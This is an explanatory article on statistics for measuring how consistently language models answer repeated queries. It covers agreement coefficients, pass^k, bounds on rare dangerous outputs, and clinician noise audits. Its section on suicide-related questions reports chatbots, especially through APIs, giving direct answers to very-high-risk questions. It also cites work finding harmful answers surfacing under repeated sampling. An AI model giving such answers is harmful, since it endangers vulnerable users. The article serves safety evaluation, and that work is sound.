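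If the model's true probability of recommending a restart is 0.8, two new runs will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The pair count gives 0.64 for this sample, but it would average 0.68 over many samples of ten runs. Squaring and adding the observed shares would overstate agreement on average, especially when there are few runs.

Entropy is most useful when there are more than two options. Suppose the advice is to restart today in eight runs, to restart next week in one and to stop permanently in one. The majority share is 0.80, the same as for an 8-to-2 split between two options, but the entropy is 0.92 bits instead of 0.72. A report needs to give the base of the logarithm. The 8-to-2 split has an entropy of 0.72 in base 2, 0.50 with natural logarithms and 0.22 in base 10.

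*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². This is pairwise agreement rescaled so that an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 1: (2p − 1)² = 2[p² + (1 − p)²] − 1.

### The small-sample trap

In the study that included the transfusion case, Landon and colleagues reported the majority share over five runs as "internal consistency". They gave its range as 0 to 1 and its lowest observed value as 0.60. But with five runs and two options, at least three runs must agree, so 0.60 is the lowest possible score.

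A fair coin tossed five times would do better on average, with a mean majority share of 0.69. Of the 32 equally likely sequences, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two, so the mean is (2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32. The table gives a fair coin's scores for other numbers of runs.

| Runs per case | Lowest possible majority share | Average majority share | Average outcome consistency | Average pairwise agreement |
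|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Only pairwise agreement has the same baseline whatever the number of runs. It still needs averaging over several cases, because five runs that split three to two on a single case give 4 agreeing pairs out of 10, which is below the 50% average for fair coin flips.

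Landon and colleagues ran each of six models five times on each of four cases. Of the 24 sets of five runs, 12 were unanimous, 6 split four to one and 6 split three to two. Coin tosses would produce only one or two unanimous sets out of 24, so the models as a group were far more consistent than chance, with an average pairwise agreement of 0.75. Grok 3, from xAI, was the exception, splitting three to two on three cases and four to one on the other. Its average majority share of 0.65 is slightly below the average for coin tosses, though 20 runs are too few to establish that the model had no real preference on these cases.

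### Why more runs find more disagreement

Some studies count a case as inconsistent if any run differs from the others. That count tends to rise with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to see the less common answer. The table shows the effect for a model that recommends a restart 80% of the time.

| Runs | Chance of at least one disagreement | Expected disagreement between pairs |
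|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 48% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 32% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 32% |

In the agent study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, five runs at a temperature of 0.7 showed some difference on half of the tasks in which Qwen placed orders and on all of those in which Llama did. The share of pairs of runs that differed was lower, at 29% for Qwen and 78% for Llama. The researchers recommend this pairwise measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs, but it is imperfect for agents because extra runs can add tasks on which the agent rarely places an order, which changes the set of tasks in the average.

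Another common method is to compare every later run with the first. In the 8-to-2 example, this gives 22% disagreement if the first run was one of the eight and 89% if it was one of the two. The average over all ten possible first runs is 36%, the same as the disagreement between pairs, but a study has only one first run per case. This adds noise, which can exaggerate a difference between models. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, the study of cancer treatment advice, later runs disagreed with the first in 22.7% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing all pairs of runs gave nearly equal rates of 25.5% and 26.0%.

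### The chance that every run succeeds

When a case has a correct answer, a developer may want to know how likely the system is to get it right on every run. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability θ, pass^k is θ^k, so a system that gets a case right 80% of the time gets it right five times in a row only 33% of the time.

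The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where an automatic test can identify a working answer, but a patient who receives several conflicting recommendations usually has no such test. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash was tried three times on each of the 48 tasks in one category. It got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54% of the tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%.

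On another category of 18 tasks, the model scored 0 on both measures. It failed every time, so its pass-or-fail result was perfectly consistent. A low pass^k can therefore come from inaccuracy, inconsistency or both. Pass^k also requires a correct answer, so it can't be used for a grey-zone case such as the transfusion decision.

With c successes in n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

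pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. Researchers average the result over tasks. In an example with 8 successes in 10 runs, *AgentWorld* (2026) gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, and describes it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too precise for a single task. If the true success rate were 80%, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%.

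The formula is correct on average because an occasional score of 10 out of 10 makes up for many low estimates, but it is very imprecise on a single task. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating an interval for a proportion, puts the success rate after 8 successes in 10 runs between 49% and 94%. The chance of eight successes in a row could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test with 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks and gives both this estimate and the simpler (c/n)^k. The simpler estimate overstates pass^k on average, but by less as the number of runs grows.

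### Correcting for chance agreement

High agreement is less informative when a model gives almost every patient the same answer, because runs on different patients would agree nearly as often as runs on the same patient. Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the cases.

The best-known measure for more than two raters is Fleiss' kappa. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, derive it from pairs of raters, and the same formula works with runs in place of raters. Suppose each case has R runs, of which x_ic give answer c on case i. If q_c is the share of all answers, across all cases, that fall in category c, then:

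P_i = Σ_c x_ic(x_ic − 1) / [R(R − 1)]

P_o = the average of P_i over the cases

P_e = Σ_c q_c²

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_i is the pairwise agreement on one case, such as the 29/45 above. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For complete data with unordered categories, D_o is 1 − P_o. The expected disagreement D_e is 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)], where n is the total number of answers and n_c the number in category c. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) explains that alpha allows for the actual number of answers, while Fleiss' kappa treats that number as infinite. The two coefficients barely differed in the paper's simulations.

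Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With Q categories, the formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* is:

P_e = [1 / (Q − 1)] Σ_c q_c(1 − q_c)

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

These measures can differ sharply when one answer dominates. Suppose a telephone health line tests a model on 20 callers, asking it five times per caller whether that person should go to hospital today. Nearly everyone in the first set of callers below can stay at home, while about half of those in the second need to go.

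| | One answer dominates | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Callers with five identical runs | 18 "stay" | 9 "stay", 9 "go" |
| Callers with a three-to-two split | 2, both mostly "stay" | 2, one in each direction |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, for kappa | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

A caller in either set has the same chance of getting different advice on a second try, so the low kappa is a misleading measure of how often the advice changes. It does reflect how little sign the first set's runs give that the model can reliably tell one caller from another. "Go" appears in only 4 of that set's 100 answers and isn't the majority answer for either of the two callers who received it. A test set in which nearly everyone should stay at home can't provide much evidence that the model can tell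 callers apart.

Real data show the same effect. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Cohen's kappa, a version for two raters, ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, while AC1 ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. They also reject applying kappa's usual labels, such as "moderate" and "substantial", to AC1, and suggest reporting two or more measures. For an advice system, one of these should be pairwise agreement because it describes what users experience.

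Correcting for chance agreement can also change a ranking. In the cancer study, GPT-5.2 had slightly higher pairwise agreement than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (74.5% vs. 74.0%) but a lower Fleiss' kappa (0.535 vs. 0.572). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 45% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Claude, whose answers were spread more evenly over the five treatment options. The 95% intervals for the two kappas overlap heavily, so the study doesn't establish which model was more stable.

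Fleiss' kappa and alpha need several cases. For the single apixaban case, Fleiss' kappa is −0.11 and alpha is 0, and any other split of the ten runs would give the same values. If every run on every case gives the same answer, both are undefined, because the formulas divide zero by zero.

### Measures for scores

Some systems give a number, such as an urgency score from 0 to 100. The basic measure is then the within-case standard deviation, s_w, which describes how far runs typically fall from the average for the same case. For n cases with R runs each, where x_ir is the score in run r on case i and x̄_i is the average for that case:

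s_w² = Σ_i Σ_r (x_ir − x̄_i)² / [n(R − 1)]

The repeatability coefficient converts this into the largest difference to expect between two runs on the same case, 95% of the time:

repeatability coefficient = √2 × 1.96 × s_w ≈ 2.77 s_w

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent runs has √2 times the standard deviation of a single run, and the 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Researchers use the coefficient to check instruments. For example, *Robotic tests for position sense and movement discrimination in the upper limb* applies it to people who took the same test twice.

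If urgency scores have a within-case standard deviation of 5 points, two runs on the same patient will usually differ by less than 14 points. A clinic can compare that figure with the gap in scores between "see today" and "see this week". The calculation assumes that the variation is roughly normally distributed and similar for all cases. It would fail for a model that usually scores a patient at 30 but occasionally at 80, so researchers should also look at the individual scores.

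The intraclass correlation compares the variation between cases with the total variation:

ICC = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²)

Here s_b is the standard deviation of the cases' true averages. The ICC depends heavily on how varied the cases are. The same model, with s_w still at 5 points, has an ICC of 400/425, or 0.94, on patients ranging from trivial complaints to emergencies (s_b = 20), but 25/50, or 0.50, on patients with similar complaints (s_b = 5), even though its scores for any one patient vary just as much in both tests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents, whose ICC depends on the range of task difficulty as well as on their consistency.

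Researchers can also calculate an ICC for the average of several runs by dividing s_w² in the formula by the number of runs. With five runs, the ICC of 0.50 above becomes 0.83. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports reliability for both one run and five. The single-run figure is the relevant one for an advice system unless the product averages several runs before it answers.

### Stable averages and changing answers

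The knee-replacement study, *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, tested ChatGPT-5.5 on the records of 24 patients in three separate runs. One task was to check each record for 17 features that might affect costs, such as diabetes or a previous knee operation, which made 408 yes-or-no decisions per run. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed features and false detections, was 0.893, 0.896 and 0.904 in the three runs.

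Any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the decisions and disagreed on 3.9% on average. Across all three runs, 24 decisions (5.9%) changed at least once. This share is higher than the pairwise average, as expected with more than two runs.

The instability was greater when the model wrote a checklist of points for the surgeon to discuss, although the number of necessary points it covered hardly changed between runs. Experts had listed 180 such points for the 24 patients, and the runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of them.

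| Runs that covered the point | Number of points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 126 | 70% |
| Two | 27 | 15% |
| One | 18 | 10% |
| None | 9 | 5% |

A quarter of the points appeared in some runs but not others. On average, two runs agreed on whether to include a point 83% of the time, and the counts give a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 and an AC1 of 0.77. The researchers also calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of points that both runs covered divided by the number that at least one covered. For the first two runs, this was 135/165, or 0.82. Jaccard similarity leaves out points that both runs missed, so a model can't raise its score by consistently omitting the same things.

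The researchers also looked for safety problems, such as invented details or unjustified reassurance about costs. In each run, three or four patients' checklists had a problem. Going by the published agreement figures, five patients were affected in at least one run but only two in all three, so any single run would have missed one or two of the five.

Some of this variation may have causes other than sampling. Reviewers judged whether a generated item matched an expert's point, and two reviewers agreed on 97.3% of these judgments. The first and last runs were also up to 11 days apart, on a web service that doesn't show the exact model version, so an unannounced update could have contributed. The 24 patients were not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to other patients.

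### What a report should state

Readers need the number of runs per case to interpret a majority share or a count of cases whose answer ever changed. They also need to know what happened to failed runs. When Zapf and colleagues randomly deleted half the ratings in three simulated data sets, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%, because it can only use complete cases, while Krippendorff's alpha was off by less than 1%. Unlike those deletions, a language model's refusals probably aren't random, so it is safer to give them their own category.

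The choice of cases directly affects kappa and the ICC, and also affects pairwise agreement, since easy cases produce few flips. Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, compare testing doctors' decisions to testing a balance, which requires a wide range of weights. For a study of stroke treatment, they aimed for a third of patients who clearly qualified, a third who clearly did not and a third in the grey zone. This mix tests a system thoroughly, but the overall figure won't match agreement in everyday use, where clear cases may be much more common. Reporting agreement separately for each group avoids this problem.

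A report should name the model version, the dates, the temperature and other settings, or state that the service hides them. In the cancer study, the service sent each GPT-5.2 query to either a fast or a slower reasoning version without revealing which. Users would get the same mixture, so the measured agreement is still relevant to them, but it can't show how much of the variation came from sampling. The report also has to give its rule for treating two answers as the same, since every agreement figure depends on it.

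Finally, each figure needs a confidence interval that treats each case as the sampling unit. In the health-line example, the 20 callers provide 200 pairs of runs. Treating those pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.97 for pairwise agreement. This is too narrow, because all the disagreement comes from two callers, and another 20 callers might include none like them, or five. Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original cases, keeps all the answers to each case together, and recalculates the measure. The bootstrap interval is wider, at about 0.85 to 1.00.

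A bootstrap cannot reveal variation that is not in the data. If all the runs agree, the estimated error is zero, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, this doesn't prove the model will always give the same result. Cases may also be related. The 50 tasks Bellibatlu and colleagues used came from only five families of similar tasks. When they resampled whole families, the interval for the share of tasks with differing orders ran from 0% to 100% in two of their four test conditions.

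## Rare answers and how many runs it takes to find them

A model's answers can agree almost perfectly across runs and still occasionally include dangerous advice. Suppose a model answers the apixaban question safely in 999 of 1,000 runs and in the other tells the man to take ten times the usual dose. Its pairwise agreement is 99.8% and its entropy is 0.01 bits. A model that says "restart tomorrow" instead of "restart today" once in 1,000 runs gets the same figures, because both measures depend only on how often the answers differ, not on how harmful the differences are.

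### From a failure rate to a number of people

The expected number of people who act on a dangerous answer is:

people affected = N × p × a

Here N is the number of people who ask, p is the probability of a dangerous answer, and a is the share of its recipients who act on it. If a million people a year ask about restarting a blood thinner, 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and a fifth of the recipients follow it, then 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 200 people a year act on a dangerous answer.

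Large values of N are realistic. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures that about 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health and that tens of millions of users ask health questions every day.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate. The failure rate has to be an average over all the ways people describe the problem. The share of people who act on a wrong answer depends on the mistake, because a pharmacist may catch a dose that is ten times too high, but there may be no one to question advice to wait until Monday to seek care.

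### What a clean test proves

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. With fewer runs, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A University of York guide uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

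| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Five runs can rule out only very high rates of dangerous advice. A model that gives dangerous advice 40% of the time would pass a five-run test 8% of the time. For the million people above, 100 clean runs (runs with no dangerous advice) are consistent with up to 6,000 people acting on dangerous advice each year, and 3,000 clean runs are consistent with up to 200. If one run fails, it takes about 4,700 runs in total to show that the rate is under 1 in 1,000.

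These limits apply to one wording of one case on one version of the model, and they assume independent runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that conditions on a shared server can make answers resemble each other, so the calculated limits may be too optimistic. In the extreme case of a fixed seed, all 3,000 runs may produce the same answer.

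Measuring how often a rare answer occurs takes even more runs than putting an upper bound on its rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs.

### Suicide-related questions, 100 runs each

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, ran one of the best-known tests that ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated the risk of answering each one (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The questions ranged from which state has the highest suicide rate to how to make an attempt succeed.

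According to 404 Media, in October 2024 the team asked three models every question 100 times each: ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two researchers then coded each of the 9,000 answers as direct if it gave specific information on the question, or nondirect if it refused, deflected or stayed general.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that, in results published in August 2025, ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time, and none of the three models ever gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question. Responses to questions between these extremes showed "significant variability", McBain said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025).

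No model failed in its 600 answers to the six very-high-risk questions, 100 per question. By the 3/n rule, each model's average failure rate across the six questions was probably below 0.5%, but its rate on any one question could have been as high as 3%.

Cantor and colleagues repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models, collecting 30,000 answers through both the public apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to build products. On very-high-risk questions, 4.6% of answers from the apps were direct, compared with 24.8% through the APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no direct answers to these questions in 600 runs of its app, but through the API it answered three of the six directly in at least 90 of 100 runs. The earlier Claude model had given no direct answers through an API, but that result did not predict how the newer model would behave.

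Some failures were rare enough for a short test to miss. On one question about how to make an attempt succeed, Gemini's app gave 3 direct answers in 100 runs, while the other four apps and all five APIs gave none. If the true failure rate is 3%, a five-run test would find no failures 86% of the time. Even 100 runs per system are too few to show that Gemini's app was worse than any particular one of the others, because a system with a 3% failure rate could also give no direct answers in 100 runs.

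Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Cantor and colleagues had GPT-4o mini classify the answers, and it disagreed with human coders on 3 of 60 sampled answers to very-high-risk questions (5%), which is more than the 3% rate in the Gemini example. To establish a rate this low, someone has to read every flagged answer and check a sample of the rest for missed failures.

A direct answer isn't always harmful. Of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 67.5% also included a referral to a crisis line or a professional.

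Tests that ask single questions also miss what can happen over a longer conversation. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. It found that newer models are far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most are still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes (Axios, 2026).

### Scoring the worst of several answers

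Worst-of-k scoring gives bad answers more weight than an average does. An evaluator collects k answers to each case, keeps the lowest score and averages these lowest scores over all cases. It is the counterpart of pass^k for graded answers. With n runs sorted from the lowest score s₁ to the highest sₙ, the estimate for one case is:

worst-of-k = Σᵢ sᵢ C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The worst-of-k formula averages the lowest score over every possible group of k runs. Suppose nine runs score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.82, the worst-of-5 score is 0.50, and the worst-of-10 score is 0.10. Two worst-of-k scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same k.

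OpenAI calls this kind of measure worst-at-k and included it in HealthBench, a 2025 test with 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the grading criteria. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower.

A drop of that size reflects fairly common lapses, such as failing to ask for missing information. Worst-of-k is poor at detecting much rarer failures. If a model usually scores 0.9 but 1 answer in 1,000 scores 0.1, a group of 16 answers includes a bad one only 1.6% of the time, and the expected worst-of-16 score is still 0.89.

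### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of many future questions will be from a much smaller test. For each test question, they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that, for the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to questions rarer than any in the test.

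Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest question has a failure rate p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has a failure rate of 0.1%. These questions mark the top 0.1% and the top 1%. From the tenth riskiest to the riskiest, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its value. If the line runs through both points, −ln p for the riskiest question falls to two-thirds of its value with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. Among 100,000 questions, it would be about 2.05, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 13%.

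Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 questions to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast failure rate was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. In a smaller experiment that counted harmful answers over repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

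The method can fail because it fits a line to only ten points, and another set of test questions can give a different slope. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The forecast assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, but they may not if people start using the system for something new. The method also needs a failure probability for each question, so someone still has to run the riskiest questions many times or obtain the model's token probabilities.

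Importance sampling estimates the failure rate on a single question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample k answers x₁ to x_k from the altered model and correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_altered(xᵢ)

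The function h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The researchers also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so thousands of runs without one on a given wording may be little evidence that another wording is safe.

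Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training. They amplify failures by reversing the effect of the training, and going further in that direction, until failures are common enough to count. They then extrapolate from about 1,000 graded answers to the trained model, where failures may be as rare as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The largest errors came from reweighting when the model could fail in several ways, because the amplified model didn't always show all of them.

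Both methods need the model's internals or its full token probabilities, which a hospital that buys a hosted service normally can't access. Kim and colleagues need only the model's answers, because they learn which inputs tend to fail and concentrate the runs on those. In one type of school arithmetic problem, 82% of an OpenAI open model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Targeting failure-prone inputs cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. The researchers could generate about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers, but patients' cases are much harder to vary this systematically.

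### More cases or more runs per case

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more cases and more runs per case. If the aim is an average score, more cases are better. For M cases with R runs each, and with s_b and s_w again standing for the variation between and within cases, the variance of the average is:

s_b²/M + s_w²/(MR)

The total number of runs, MR, is fixed, so the second term stays the same however the tester divides the budget. Only more cases can reduce the first term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its procedure therefore adds questions before anything else.

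For rare failures, the choice depends on what the tester wants to rule out. The table shows what a tester can conclude from 3,000 runs without a failure, if the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle.

| Design | Upper limit on the failure rate of any one tested case | Upper limit on the share of all cases that fail every time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, 1 run each | 95% | 0.1% |
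| 30 cases, 100 runs each | 3% | 10% |
| 1 case, 3,000 runs | 0.1% | 95% |

Giving some questions more runs than others can combine some of the advantages. *Position* (2025) proposes a short pilot on every question, followed by Neyman allocation, which divides the remaining runs in proportion to each question's standard deviation in the pilot. A tester can also multiply each standard deviation by a weight for the harm a wrong answer would do.

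This works well for common disagreements but can fail badly for rare ones. A question with five identical pilot answers has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no further runs, even if 1 answer in 1,000 could kill someone. Weighting for harm doesn't help, because any weight times zero is zero. High-harm cases need a minimum number of runs that doesn't depend on the pilot.

The RAND study's questions can illustrate the effect of such a minimum. Cantor and colleagues ran each of 30 questions 100 times on each app, for a total of 3,000 runs per app. The same total would allow 400 runs on each of the six very-high-risk questions and 25 on each of the other 24. If a very-high-risk question then produced no failures, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate would be 0.75% instead of 3%. For the other questions, that limit would rise to about 11%. This is a good trade-off for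 questions such as which state has the highest suicide rate, but less so for the high-risk questions just below the top group.

Testers can also save runs by stopping early on some cases. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) stops sampling once an estimate is precise or stable enough. On a test of 200 items with ten runs each, this cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and left the overall conclusions unchanged. The method is more cautious about stopping when measured performance is close to zero, where rare successes matter most. A test of medical advice needs the same caution when performance looks perfect, since a model with a rare, dangerous failure would also usually produce a long series of safe answers.

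## How much clinicians differ on identical cases

Doctors also give different answers to the same question. Records of ordinary practice are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a doctor decides each real case only once, and two doctors who treat at different rates may have different patients. With vignettes, researchers can compare doctors on the same case, and can test each doctor's consistency by sending the case again later.

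Fahed and colleagues describe how to measure clinicians' agreement on treatment decisions. Researchers assemble a varied set of patients with the same clinical problem, describe each one using only the essential facts, and ask clinicians to choose independently from a fixed list of options. They compare different clinicians' choices on each case to measure inter-rater agreement. To measure intra-rater agreement, which is how well each clinician's choices match their own earlier ones, they send the same clinicians the same cases weeks later in a different order. For a yes-or-no decision, Fahed and colleagues recommend at least ten clinicians and 30 to 50 patients.

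### Noise and its components

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. Bias, by contrast, is an average error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too high is biased, while one whose readings vary for the same weight is noisy.

A noise audit applies the vignette method to an organization. Its professionals judge the same cases independently, and the auditors measure how far the judgments differ, without needing to know the right answers. An online textbook chapter, also called *Noise*, describes a score for judgments expressed as amounts. If two people set prices of $200 and $400, the prices differ by 67% of their average, and the audit averages this figure over all pairs of people. An audit of ten types of decision at two financial firms found average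 differences of 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, far more than the firms had expected. Experienced staff did not appear to be less noisy.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the total, which they call system noise, into components that add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise comes from differences in the judges' averages, as when one doctor is generally more cautious than another. Stable pattern noise comes from judges' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times.

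Suppose two doctors each score the urgency of two patients from 0 to 100, and do so twice.

| | Patient X | Patient Y | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 69 and 51 | 47 and 65 | 58 |
| Doctor B | 29 and 11 | 55 and 73 | 42 |
| Patient's average | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The doctors' averages are 8 points above and below 50, so level noise is 8. Patient X averages 40 and Doctor A generally scores 8 points high, so A's average for X should be about 48. It is 60, which is 12 points higher. A's average for Y is 12 points lower than expected, and B's averages deviate by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so stable pattern noise is 12. Each score is 9 points from that doctor's own average for the patient, so occasion noise is 9.

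Pattern noise is therefore √(12² + 9²) = 15, and system noise is √(8² + 15²) = 17. In a real study with only two scores per doctor and patient, the averages would still contain some occasion noise, so the researchers would have to correct the other components for it.

All three components of noise can make two doctors differ on the same case, but only occasion noise can make one doctor answer it differently the second time, because that doctor's general caution and habits stay the same. Occasion noise is the human counterpart of sampling variability, so repeated runs of a model are most comparable to one clinician answering the same case twice.

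*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms more loosely, equating pattern noise with intra-rater reliability and level noise with inter-rater reliability. In one of its examples, a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. This is stable pattern noise, but a test of intra-rater reliability would not detect it, because the doctor would refer the same farmer both times.

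Their review found 14 studies, none of which used the term "noise", so the reviewers assigned the categories themselves. They identified pattern noise in seven studies but occasion noise in only three, so the review contains little evidence about doctors contradicting themselves. They searched for "noise" or "random variability" combined with "medical decision making", which would miss many studies that describe the same thing as rater agreement.

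### Differences between clinicians

One of the larger agreement studies concerned thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. Trials had shown large benefits by 2015, but most had enrolled only the patients most likely to do well, which left doctors unsure about everyone else. In *Intravenous thrombolysis and thrombectomy decisions in acute ischemic stroke* (2019), Ducroux and colleagues sent 41 stroke cases to 86 French clinicians, of whom 60 were neurologists and 26 were interventional neuroradiologists, who perform the procedure. Each description gave the patient's age and sex, the time of onset and severity of symptoms, and a few brain images, which is roughly what hospitals share when they arrange an urgent transfer.

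Fahed and colleagues illustrate their method with a study in which individual neurologists chose thrombectomy for 30% to 90% of the patients, and individual neuroradiologists for 37% to 98%. Everyone saw the same patients, so these ranges suggest considerable level noise. The two specialties had similar averages, so specialty explains little of the spread. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the clinicians disagreed with the rest.

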